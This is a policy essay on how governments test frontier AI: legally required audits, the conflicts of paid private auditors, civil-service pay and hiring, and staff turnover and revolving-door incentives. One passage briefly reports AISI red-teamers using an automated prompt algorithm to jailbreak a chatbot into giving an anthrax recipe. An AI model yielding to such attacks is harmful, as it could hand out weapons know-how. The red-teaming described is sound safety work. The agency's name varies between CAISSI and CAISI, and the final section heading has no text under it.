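An audit under SB 315 is narrower than a safety test. The auditor checks whether a developer complies with the law's requirements for frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These requirements cover subjects such as risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the use of outside evaluators. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework without running any itself. Such an audit might therefore miss a developer whose tests were too easy, though it would catch one that skipped them.

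The White House has obtained similar promises from a larger group of companies, but they are voluntary. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its AI accord in September 2026, and the White House published the first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also promised controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

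| Date | What is due | Legally binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Accord: form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls | No |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act and most of SB 315 take effect | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord: have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a review by an independent board committee | No |
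| 1 January 2028 | SB 315: annual outside audits begin | Yes |
| 1 January 2028 | SB 813: California's deadline for certifying verification organisations | No, developers may choose whether to use them |
| 1 January 2029 | AB 1405: California's registry of auditors is due | No, the duty to register falls on auditors |

The first auditors will probably set the profession's customs before a public body has approved any of them. Six of the largest AI companies are due to hire auditors a year before California has to certify any verification organisation, and two years before its registry is due. Illinois will require audits a year before that registry is due. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the Illinois timetable gave the field only about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

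European rules may also create work for outside evaluators. The EU's code of practice says developers of models with systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that some people read this as implying a need for independent auditors, although the AI Act does not explicitly require audits of developers' evaluation procedures.

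### When the developer pays the auditor

Under both SB 315 and the accord, the developer hires its own auditor. Critics object that an auditor who reports a serious problem risks losing the client. Banning auditors from owning shares in the developer does not remove this risk, because the hope of another contract can influence them just as much.

Hadfield and Clark take the danger seriously. They cite the credit-rating agencies, which gave good ratings to risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The law protected the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and no part of government formally supervised them. Hadfield and Clark also cite the weak federal supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

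Supporters of private auditing mainly reply that an auditor that goes easy on clients could lose its licence and its whole business. Rival auditors would also have a reason to expose it. Supporters add that public regulators can be captured too, through lobbying, shared professional networks and reliance on information from industry. That is true, but a government agency does not lose its income when a developer dislikes its findings.

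The Federation of American Scientists has a stronger proposal, in which a clearinghouse assigns the auditors so that a developer cannot reward a friendly one with more work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a similar system, with a common fund run by an independent non-profit and rules on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods they may use. Either arrangement would also help auditors pay for computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office notes in *California is deciding who may verify AI*.

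The federation's fee is optional, though, so a developer could avoid the assigned auditor by staying out of the scheme. Illinois makes audits compulsory but lets the developer choose the auditor. A law that combined compulsory audits with neutral assignment would answer most of the objection about payment.

### How much expertise supervision takes

Someone still has to judge the auditors, and the case for private testing depends on this being easier than testing the models. Hadfield and Clark suggest that it could be, because a government would supervise five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies that make AI systems for a particular use.

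That comparison works for AI in hiring or banking, but not for frontier AI. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so five to ten auditors would give the government about as many organisations to supervise as before. Competition would also be hard to sustain in such a small market. With six developers and five auditors, most auditors would have one client and depend on it for their income. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market, and they hope that private regulators will operate in many countries. But the main American developers already sell worldwide, so operating in more countries would bring auditors few new clients.

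Any saving therefore has to come from doing less work on each organisation, and how much less depends on whether officials can observe the outcome. With self-driving cars, a transport department can count accidents and compare the results of different private regulators. It needs statisticians and good records, but very few staff who understand the cars' software. Officials have no comparable measure for biological weapons, because if nobody has used a model to build one, the auditor may have done excellent work or attackers may not have tried yet. They therefore need specialists who can judge the quality of the auditor's tests.

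Financial auditing is the precedent that supporters cite most. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. *Financial Assurance*, from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reports suggestions for a similar board for AI and judges the financial system relatively effective. The board's inspectors can check audits against detailed accounting rules, but AI evaluation has few settled rules, so inspectors of AI auditors would have to rely more on their own technical judgement. Supervision should become easier as standards develop, although rapid changes in the models could make those standards out of date.

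The accounting board also has several hundred employees, far more than any government's AI testing body. It supervises the auditors of thousands of companies, so an AI equivalent could be much smaller. Still, its size shows that a law requiring private audits is not enough to make them reliable.

The best argument for relying on private auditors is that a government supervisor can check samples of their work. It could give every auditor the same model with a hidden flaw and see which of them found it. It could also repeat a few randomly chosen audits each year. Auditors would then have a reason to do all their work carefully, because they would not know which results the government would check.

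Relying on private auditors might let a fully equipped US centre do without about 66 of the 185 staff in the Institute for Progress's estimate, or just over a third. This rough figure assumes that auditors would do the routine testing and the centre would repeat one audit in five, so it would need 8 people to run evaluations instead of 39. It also assumes that auditors would build many of the tests, so the centre would need only half of the 70 people who would otherwise develop evaluations and standards. The figure doesn't count anyone hired to license and inspect the auditors.

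The government would still need to keep people in every field who are at least as skilled as the auditors, even if it checked only a few audits. Hadfield and Clark accept much of this. They write that their plan might ease the recruitment problem but would not remove it, and that governments will still have to increase their in-house technical expertise.

Private auditors could be most useful in an emergency. For example, an auditor who already had access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 could have checked Amazon's claim about the models' safeguards within hours. But if Anthropic had chosen and paid that auditor, officials would have had reason to doubt a reassuring answer and would have needed their own experts to check it.

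## Whether governments can hire at public-sector pay

Governments need specialists to test models or supervise private auditors, but developers compete for the same people and typically pay them more than twice as much. The UK's AISI has still hired over a hundred technical staff, so lower pay doesn't rule out a capable team. But AISI also recruits quickly, hires foreigners and has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, and these advantages may matter as much as its salaries.

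### What testing bodies and developers pay

The public salaries below come from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* for its cyber team, NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) and job postings that Transformer examined. The figure for developers comes from the America First Policy Institute. Pounds are converted to dollars at $1.35 per pound.

| Employer and job | Annual pay | In US dollars | Date |
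|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | $88,000–$196,000 | November 2026 |
| CAISSI, research scientist | $121,785–$197,200 | $121,785–$197,200 | February 2026 |
| EU AI Office, recent postings | Given in dollars | $55,000–$120,000 | Autumn 2025 |
| AI companies, median software engineer | More than $500,000, including shares | More than $500,000 | Cited in 2026 |

AISI's top salary is almost the same as CAISI's, so its reputation for paying well is deserved only by the standards of the British civil service. AISI reaches its salaries by adding a technical allowance to a much lower base salary. At the lowest technical level, the base is £40,850 and the allowance is between £24,150 and £34,150. At the highest, the base is £76,475 and the allowance is £68,525, nearly half of the total.

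Staff receive the allowance with their normal pay and can spend it as they like, but it doesn't count towards their pensions. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the employer's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of base salary. At the highest level that is about £22,000 a year, and it would be about £42,000 if the allowance counted too. Splitting pay this way saves AISI money but weakens one of the usual attractions of a public-sector job.

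Staff of the European Commission's AI Office pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and Transformer describes their tax obligations as minimal. A Brussels salary is therefore worth more than the same gross salary in London or Washington, but the tax advantage does not come close to closing the pay gap with AI developers. Even if an EU employee kept all of a $120,000 salary and a developer's engineer lost half of $500,000 in tax, the engineer would take home more than twice as much.

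The $500,000 figure is from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their earnings, and it combines salary, bonuses and shares. Salaries alone are lower. In 2025, the salaries in Anthropic's US advertisements for research engineers commonly started at a little over $300,000, about one and a half times the most that CAISI offered its research scientist. Much of the remaining gap is equity, which governments cannot offer. Federal conflict-of-interest rules can widen the gap further. The America First Policy Institute says experts hesitate to join the government because they would have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

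Median pay is also a poor guide to what the best-paid researchers earn. Transformer reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. To pay even half as much, a testing body would have to offer at least $500,000.

### Ways to exceed the US pay ceiling

The top of CAISSI's 2026 advertisement is $2,000 above the 2025 ceiling of $195,200 for GS-15, the highest grade on the normal federal scale.

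Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with approval from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM). But salary, bonuses and awards together could not exceed $250,600 in 2025, so an employee at the top of the scale could receive only about $55,000 extra. NIST can also use separate pay scales for senior scientists, according to the Institute for Progress.

Critical position pay, which Congress created in 1990 for jobs that need an extremely high level of expertise, goes further. An agency must show that the job is critical to an important mission, that the candidate is exceptionally well qualified and that other incentives would not be enough. Agencies have used the authority sparingly, as OPM's director acknowledged when he relaxed its rules in August 2026 (Kupor, 2026, *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority*). Agencies can now request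 salaries up to $253,100 without showing "exceptional circumstances", and the director can approve higher salaries without asking the president each time.

The law still limits critical pay to 800 posts across the government. In May 2026 President Trump set aside up to 400 of them, at salaries of up to $400,000, for people working on investments related to national security. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) lists the Commerce Department among the agencies that could benefit. Commerce, which houses CAISI, may therefore be able to offer $400,000 to an expert in mining deals, but it would have to make a separate case for an AI tester.

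That case should be easy to make, since the rules cover any scientific or technical field. But the pay is less secure than an ordinary salary. OPM reviews it every year, and an employee who has been warned that it is temporary cannot appeal if the agency reduces it. The agency must also pay for it from its existing budget.

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the Obernolte bill now before the U.S. Congress, would let the centre hire up to 15 "critical technical experts" outside the normal rules on appointments and pay. Their pay could not exceed the vice president's official salary, which is a little under $300,000. Fifteen experts could lead the centre's main teams, but most of the testers under them would still be on ordinary pay.

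The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would expire five years after becoming law, so its higher salaries may not attract people who want a long career in government. A broader House bill would allow similar salaries and give the centre $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

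### The cost of paying half as much as developers

Governments can't afford to match developers' pay, but a government might hope to offer half the $500,000 median, or $250,000, and rely on the appeal of the work to make up the difference. The table shows the estimated cost of raising the pay of 100 technical staff to $250,000 from the middle of each body's advertised range.

| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
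|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of advertised range | $142,000 | $159,000 | $87,500 |
| Increase per person | $108,000 | $91,000 | $162,500 |
| Annual cost for 100 people | $10.8 million (£8 million) | $9.1 million | $16.3 million |
| Budget used for comparison | £60 million a year | $10 million a year | $55 million initial funding |
| Cost as share of that budget | 13% | 91% | 30% |

AISI could afford the increase, which would cost about 13 per cent of its planned budget, or 8 per cent if the extra money in the October 2026 Budget raises its funding to £100 million a year. Payroll taxes would add to the cost, but developers pay less in London than in California, so paying half the London rate would probably cost less than the figure in the table.

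CAISSI can't afford 100 technical staff at any competitive salary. Even for the 28 or so people its budget covers, raising salaries to $250,000 would cost $2.5 million, a quarter of the budget, so the centre would have to employ fewer people or buy less computing. The law is less of an obstacle, because $250,000 is just below the new ceiling for critical position pay, and 100 posts would use a quarter of the critical-pay places left after the investment specialists are counted.

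The European figures are the roughest, because the office's initial funding was not a regular annual budget. EU salaries are also lightly taxed, so the office could match the take-home pay from a $250,000 salary elsewhere with a lower salary. The office's main difficulty is that EU pay scales are rigid. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that they leave little room to attract people from the private sector.

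### Hiring speed and the UK's class approvals

Good candidates for AI jobs usually have other offers, so a slow employer can lose them even if it pays enough. In 2024 AISI told the regulator of civil service recruitment that its candidates expected to start work about a week after applying. The usual rules require fair and open competition, which takes much longer because the employer has to advertise each job, compare all the applicants and appoint the best.

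The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the regulator's solution, a new kind of exemption called a class approval. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act already allowed the commission to exempt an appointment from open competition when the needs of the civil service justified it. A class approval covers a type of job instead of a single appointment, so AISI can recruit a limited number of people for jobs of that type without advertising each one.

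The commission attached several safeguards:

- The approval specifies the type of role and how AISI must assess candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews.
- AISI reports regularly to the commission, which monitors whether it is meeting the conditions.
- The commission started with a small pilot and increased the number of exemptions only as AISI's reporting improved.
- The commission publishes every exemption it approves for more senior posts, those at Pay Band 2 and above.

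Hiring without open competition risks favouritism, especially in a small field where many candidates know the people hiring them. Skills tests reduce that risk but do not remove it, because AISI still decides whom to invite. The commission considers the pilot a success and has extended the approach to other organisations. But its account includes no figures on how much faster AISI's hiring became, and a regulator has an interest in presenting its own scheme favourably.

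AISI's standard hiring process for technical jobs still has one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. Security vetting can also narrow the pool of candidates, since the most demanding clearance usually requires ten years of recent residence in the UK. But not every role needs vetting, and AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas.

US agencies have a similar shortcut, direct-hire authority, which lets them skip the usual ranking of applicants for hard-to-fill jobs. CAISI has used it to recruit a research scientist and cyber experts, on the grounds that NIST faces a "severe shortage of candidates" in those occupations. That phrase is the legal test for using the authority, not a count of applicants. Direct hiring speeds up selection, but not background checks or the paperwork before the first day.

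### Recruitment at the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has had the most trouble filling senior posts. In autumn 2025, more than a year after its launch, it still had no head for its AI safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed the previous December. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting months for an answer.

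The office did attract some strong researchers. Jan Brauner came from the University of Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. It also recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. These hires suggest the work appeals to capable people even at EU salaries, but at least two employees left for AISI in 2025.

Nationality rules make the search harder. The office can hire only EU citizens, and Baneth said there was also an unwritten political wish for a mix of nationalities. Many European AI researchers have already moved to the United States or London, and those in Paris or Amsterdam would still have to move to Brussels. AISI could consider all of these people and their American colleagues.

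The 2026 recruitment round keeps most of these restrictions. The 40 or so posts planned for 2027 still depend on the EU's budget and offer one-year contracts that can be extended to six years in total, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so the number of new testers will be well below 40.

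Candidates had to apply by 8 September 2026, but an application only puts them in a database. When a post becomes vacant, the office searches the database and may invite the best matches to an interview and to the EU's standard multiple-choice tests, which they must pass to be hired. An expert in breaking AI safeguards could therefore apply in September, hear nothing until the following spring and then have to take a general civil-service test. The office could probably recruit more testers by shortening this process, even if it could not raise salaries.

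### What higher pay does to recruitment

In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), the economists Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested whether higher pay brings better people into government or merely attracts those who care most about money. Mexico's government was hiring community development workers for poor municipalities, and the economists randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise a salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted applicants who had higher IQ scores and better-paid previous jobs, and who were no less interested in public service. It also increased the share of candidates who accepted an offer by about 15 percentage points. The economists estimated that a 10 per cent increase in pay would raise the supply of recruits by roughly 20 per cent.

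The finding about motivation probably applies to AI researchers better than that estimate does, so governments have some reason to expect that higher pay would not drive away people who care about the work. But the higher Mexican salary was only a third above the lower one and was good pay by local standards. Raising AISI's pay to $250,000 would be an increase of about 76 per cent and would still leave its staff earning half what they could elsewhere. Higher pay also can't quickly increase the small number of people who can test frontier models.

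*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Nava Ashraf and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of advertising career prospects to potential community health workers in Zambia. The job and the pay were the same, but the advertisements varied across 48 districts. Half emphasised the chance of a career in the health service and half helping the community. The career advertisements attracted more capable applicants. The people hired through them made 29 per cent more household visits, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25 per cent compared with the other districts.

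The Zambian result suggests that AI testing bodies should advertise a job's career prospects as well as its value to the public. AISI already promises access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and opportunities to publish. But in Zambia the career prospects were promotions within the health service, whereas an AI tester's best-paid next job is usually at a developer. Advertising career prospects could therefore attract people who plan to leave soon.

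Pay reforms at two American regulators come closer to what CAISSI's supporters want, though neither was an experiment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about a third of the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff left between 1998 and 2000. In January 2002 Congress allowed the commission to match salaries at other financial regulators, which were well above the normal federal scale.

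Turnover later fell, but the stock market had also collapsed, so banks and law firms were hiring fewer people. The commission's budget also grew sharply after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. Both changes make it hard to isolate the effect of pay. Even with higher salaries, the commission still struggled to hire accountants quickly, so in 2003 Congress passed a separate law exempting accountants, economists and examiners from the usual competitive hiring procedures.

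Like AI testers, the commission's lawyers could earn much more at private firms. But experience at the commission stays valuable to law firms for many years, while an AI researcher who spends several years away from building models may fall behind. To attract AI researchers, governments may therefore need to offer more than pay, such as good access to models and time for research.

The closest legal precedent is at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets the FDA hire outstanding scientists without the usual competition and pay them up to the president's salary of $400,000. That is more than CAISSI's 15 experts would earn under the Obernolte bill, and the FDA can hire far more people on these terms. Fees from drug and device companies also fund much of the FDA's review work, a source of money that CAISSI lacks.

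The number of people hired under the Cures Act doesn't show how many would have joined anyway. Drug reviewers are also easier to replace than AI testers, since universities and hospitals train many doctors and statisticians. But the Act does establish that Congress will let a safety agency pay scientists several times the typical federal salary.

### The federal hiring drives

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started an "AI talent surge", one of two recent US government efforts to recruit technologists in large numbers. By July 2024 the White House had counted more than 200 hires. They were spread across many agencies and included data scientists and other supporting specialists, so only some could have tested a frontier model. But the government did attract technical staff within months at close to ordinary federal pay.

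Many did not stay long. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration then dismissed large numbers of employees still on probation, a group that includes most recent hires. AI experts were among the workers who left, according to Nextgov's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent*.

The bill in that article, the AI Talent Act of December 2025, would set up teams that recruit technical staff for several agencies at once and test candidates' skills. One sponsor blames unfilled jobs on private companies that "can hire faster and pay more" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2025)), and the bill mainly addresses hiring speed.

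The same month, the Trump administration launched its own drive, the US Tech Force, which places early-career technologists in agencies for up to two years. It aimed to recruit 1,000 people in its first cohort and received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. The institute also suggests that Congress could pay a third of each recruit's salary for $50 million, which implies salaries of about $150,000. Many people were evidently willing to consider government work at that pay.

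Getting them into jobs took much longer. The programme began offering candidates to agencies around April 2026. By May it had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the original goal.

Officials have blamed the hiring process more than pay. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said bringing recruits on board takes a long time even after Tech Force has found them. Another official pointed to rules that give military veterans priority. OPM says that agencies want the recruits and that it will still reach 1,000 of them.

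The numbers do not show that CAISSI could fill its posts in the same way. An early-career software engineer can help build tests, but the centre also needs people who have trained large models or studied dangerous pathogens. Some newer tracks come closer to meeting that need. NASA Force looks for more experienced private-sector engineers, and the Pentagon started a track called War Force in June (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Kupor plans further tracks for particular departments (Robles 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), and the Commerce Department could request one for AI testing.

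Tech Force also lets people take leave from a private employer, work full-time for the government and keep their deferred pay. That could make a temporary move affordable for an AI developer's employee who holds valuable shares. They would still have a financial interest in the company, though, so CAISI would have to keep them away from tests of the company's models.

### Evidence that would settle the question

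Testing bodies could answer much of this question with records they probably already have. For each technical vacancy, they could publish how many qualified people applied, what salary each finalist was offered, who declined, what job they took instead, and how many days passed between application, offer and first day of work. Higher pay should help if most people who decline cite the salary, but a faster process would probably help more if many good candidates withdraw before receiving an offer.

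These records would miss people who never apply, and an experiment could help count them. AISI could advertise similar jobs at £105,000 in some recruitment rounds and £185,000 in others, choosing the salary at random. It would compare how many applicants passed the same technical tests and how many accepted an offer. To avoid paying colleagues different amounts for the same work, it could give everyone the higher salary once they had accepted. With 20 hires at each advertised salary, the extra pay would cost at most £3.2 million a year, about 5 per cent of AISI's planned budget. An experiment this small could detect only large effects, but that would be enough because a small effect would not justify raising everyone's pay.

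In the United States, the August 2026 rules on critical pay could provide similar evidence without an experiment. Agencies already have to report to OPM each year on how they use critical pay. If CAISSI failed to fill ten posts at $197,000 but filled the same posts within a few months at $250,000, the pay ceiling would have been the obstacle. If the posts stayed empty, Congress would have reason to look at the centre's hiring process, access to models and political stability before raising salaries again.

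## Whether staff stay, and what follows when they leave for industry

A testing body that fills its posts may still lose staff within a few years, possibly to the companies whose models they tested. The body can lose knowledge that is hard to replace, and staff who hope to work for a developer may treat it leniently before they leave.

### What leaves with a tester

When testers leave, some of their knowledge stays behind in the tools they used. In May 2026 four experts at AISI asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). If the four leave, their successors will still have the algorithm. AISI also publishes many of its tools, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety non-profits around the world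 have adopted them, so outsiders can help keep them working.

Judgement is harder to hand over. An experienced tester knows which setups are worth trying, when a low score means the test is broken, and which of a developer's engineers give straight answers. A newcomer has to learn most of this by doing the work.

A body with 100 testers who stay for two years on average has to replace 50 of them every year. If they stay for four years, it has to replace 25. If newcomers achieve nothing useful in their first six months, the body would lose roughly a quarter of its testing capacity with two-year stays and an eighth with four-year stays, even if it filled every vacancy at once.

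Some turnover is useful because skills in this field go out of date. AISI's researchers get no information from developers about how the top models are trained, according to The Star. A recruit who has just left a developer knows something about this, and much more than a colleague who left three years ago.

### Fixed terms at DARPA and the US Digital Service

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, plans for turnover. Its roughly 100 programme managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for three to five years, and about a quarter leave each year. These short terms give managers little time to build up power within the agency or protect old projects. They also attract people who would never accept a civil service career.

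DARPA can cope with so many departures because a programme often ends at about the same time as its manager's term. Outside teams do the research. Career staff and support contractors, many of whom stay much longer, handle the contracts and remember earlier programmes.

Much of an AI testing body's work is ongoing, because staff have to compare each new model with previous ones. If the person who ran last year's biology test has left, their successor may not know whether a higher score reflects a more dangerous model or a better test setup. DARPA's fixed-term appointments therefore suit people who invent tests better than people who run them on every release.

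The US Digital Service, which lost its original role in 2025, limited its engineers to four years, and many stayed for only one or two. The White House set it up in 2014, after the failed launch of the government's health insurance website, to send small teams into agencies whose online services were in trouble. The teams repaired each service and handed it over to the agency, which worked only if the agency had permanent staff or a competent contractor to maintain it.

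AISI recruits in a similar spirit. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and some describe their work as a government "tour of duty". A testing body could hire such people as specialists for two to four years, with a smaller group of career staff to maintain the tests and keep records for comparing models. The career staff would have to be technically strong, or the knowledge would still leave with the specialists.

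### The Government Digital Service after 2015

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) lost much of its founding team in 2015. The Cabinet Office had created it in 2011 to bring software engineers and designers into government, and it replaced hundreds of departmental websites with a single site, GOV.UK. Francis Maude, the minister who had backed GDS in arguments with other departments, left the Cabinet Office in May 2015. Mike Bracken, the executive director of GDS, left in September, and several senior colleagues left around the same time. Some of them later worked together at Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments.

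GOV.UK kept running after the founders of the Government Digital Service (GDS) left, and departments' online services still had to meet the standard that GDS had written. The founders had turned this part of their knowledge into code and rules that their successors could maintain.

Work that depended on persuading other departments went less well. In 2017 the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, reported that the Government Digital Service (GDS) had found it difficult to redefine its role as it grew. Verify, GDS's system for checking people's identities online, had 3.6 million users by early 2019, against a target of 25 million by 2020.

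The departures were not the only cause of this. Verify was already behind schedule when Bracken left, and GDS lost its minister and its senior managers in the same year, so the effects of the two losses are hard to separate. Still, GDS's experience suggests that an AI testing body's tools are more likely than its influence to survive a change of leadership. AISI is especially vulnerable because it relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and some of that goodwill presumably depends on developers knowing and trusting particular staff.

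### What is known about departures from the AI testing bodies

AISI, the US testing centre and the EU AI Office publish no figures on how long their staff stay, how many leave each year or where they go. Most of the evidence is about senior staff, whose departures make the news.

AISI has lost much of its early leadership. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped create the institute, left in August 2024 after two years in the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. A year later Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director, replacing Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the institute had two new directors, its chief technology officer had stepped back from full-time work, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had announced that he was leaving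 after about two years. Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategy principal, also left after two years, to run the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Several of these people remain involved in the government's AI work. Ilott now leads its AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Cabinet Office says the former technology chief, Jade Leung, is AISI's vice-chair and advises the same taskforce on security, while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives family reasons for his move and calls AISI his favourite job to date. He will found a non-profit for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, and continue to advise the institute. AISI can still consult all three, which should reduce the loss of expertise.

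Ilott, Leung, Irving and Goebelbecker all moved to jobs outside the AI companies. That is mildly encouraging, but they are senior people with established reputations, so their choices are weak evidence of what young engineers will do.

The American centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months and gave no public reason (Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). In a centre with a few dozen staff, one specialist's resignation can end a line of work. The EU AI Office can also lose good people who want to stay, because many of its contracts are limited to six years.

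Average length of service would be a misleading measure of retention at AISI. CAIF describes the institute as growing from dozens to hundreds of staff during Goebelbecker's two years there, so most employees would be fairly new even if nobody had ever left. A more informative measure would be how many of the people who joined in a given year are still there later.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tracks how long US bank regulators stay in regulation. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. More educated regulators left sooner, and more regulators left for private jobs when the economy was booming. AI testing bodies recruit highly educated people during an AI boom, so they will probably find it harder to keep staff than bank regulators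 do.

### Whether the hope of an industry job makes officials lenient

The movement of staff in either direction between a regulator and the industry it oversees is known as the revolving door. The most blatant cases are crimes. Darleen Druyun, a US Air Force official, went to prison for nine months for approving a Boeing contract at an inflated price to improve her chances of a job there. Economists are more interested in officials who break no law but have their next employer in mind.

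There are two main theories about how the prospect of an industry job affects officials. The first is that they go easy on companies that might hire them. Economists call this rent-seeking or a quid pro quo, even when there is no explicit deal. The second, the human-capital theory, is that companies hire former officials for their expertise, so ambitious officials try to show their skill by being strict. In a variant that Lucca and colleagues call regulatory schooling, officials favour complex rules because knowing them will be worth more in the private sector.

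#### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The best-known evidence for strictness comes from the lawyers who take companies to court for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 of them, who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms. The study compared these lawyers with the rest on the damages they won, how often their cases led to criminal proceedings, and how often they charged the company's chief executive personally.

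In cases with damages, the lawyers who left for law firms won larger sums than their colleagues. Their cases did not differ from their colleagues' in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of charges against the chief executive. The differences were larger for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on the economists' measure of this specialism was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent increase in the likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent increase in the likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

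The most able lawyers may both win more and get the best job offers. When deHaan and colleagues tried to control for ability, using legal education and experience, the results held. They also found some signs of leniency, for example among lawyers who joined firms with many former SEC staff, but only on some measures.

A more serious limitation is that they could study only cases in which the SEC had already filed charges. A lawyer might try to please a future employer by dropping an investigation, and the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated but never charged. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

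#### Bank and financial regulators

Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 online CVs of current and former bank regulators, and compared job changes with severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, which is the opposite of what one would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs.

This fits the schooling theory, because banks under pressure need people who understand the rules. But the comparison does not show how individual regulators behaved. Those who left in a strict year might have been the most lenient people in the office, and Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule this out.

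In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied how companies changed after hiring former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. Their sample covered 994 listed financial firms, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. In the quarter after such a hire, the share-price volatility specific to the firm fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average level. The firms also reduced their debt relative to their assets. Hiring an executive without regulatory experience had no such effect, nor did hiring someone from an agency that did not regulate the firm.

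Shive and Forster conclude that firms often hire former regulators to get their risks under control, perhaps because the regulator has asked them to. They found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before a hire or the two years after. But they could see only publicly disclosed enforcement, so they conclude merely that any trading of favours "is not flagrant".

#### Patent examiners

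The strongest evidence of leniency towards future employers comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Because each examiner dealt with many firms, the economists could compare an examiner's decisions on applications from a future employer with the same examiner's decisions on applications from other firms. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they favoured.

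Patent examiners who left for law firms had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms. Those patents received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker applications.

The examiners may have favoured these firms for other reasons, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for signs that job prospects were the cause. Leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring many examiners. It also extended to other firms in the eventual employer's postal district, and to firms near the examiner's old university, where he or she was more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the office did not favour firms near their old universities. Together, these findings are hard to explain without the prospect of a job.

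#### Drug reviewers

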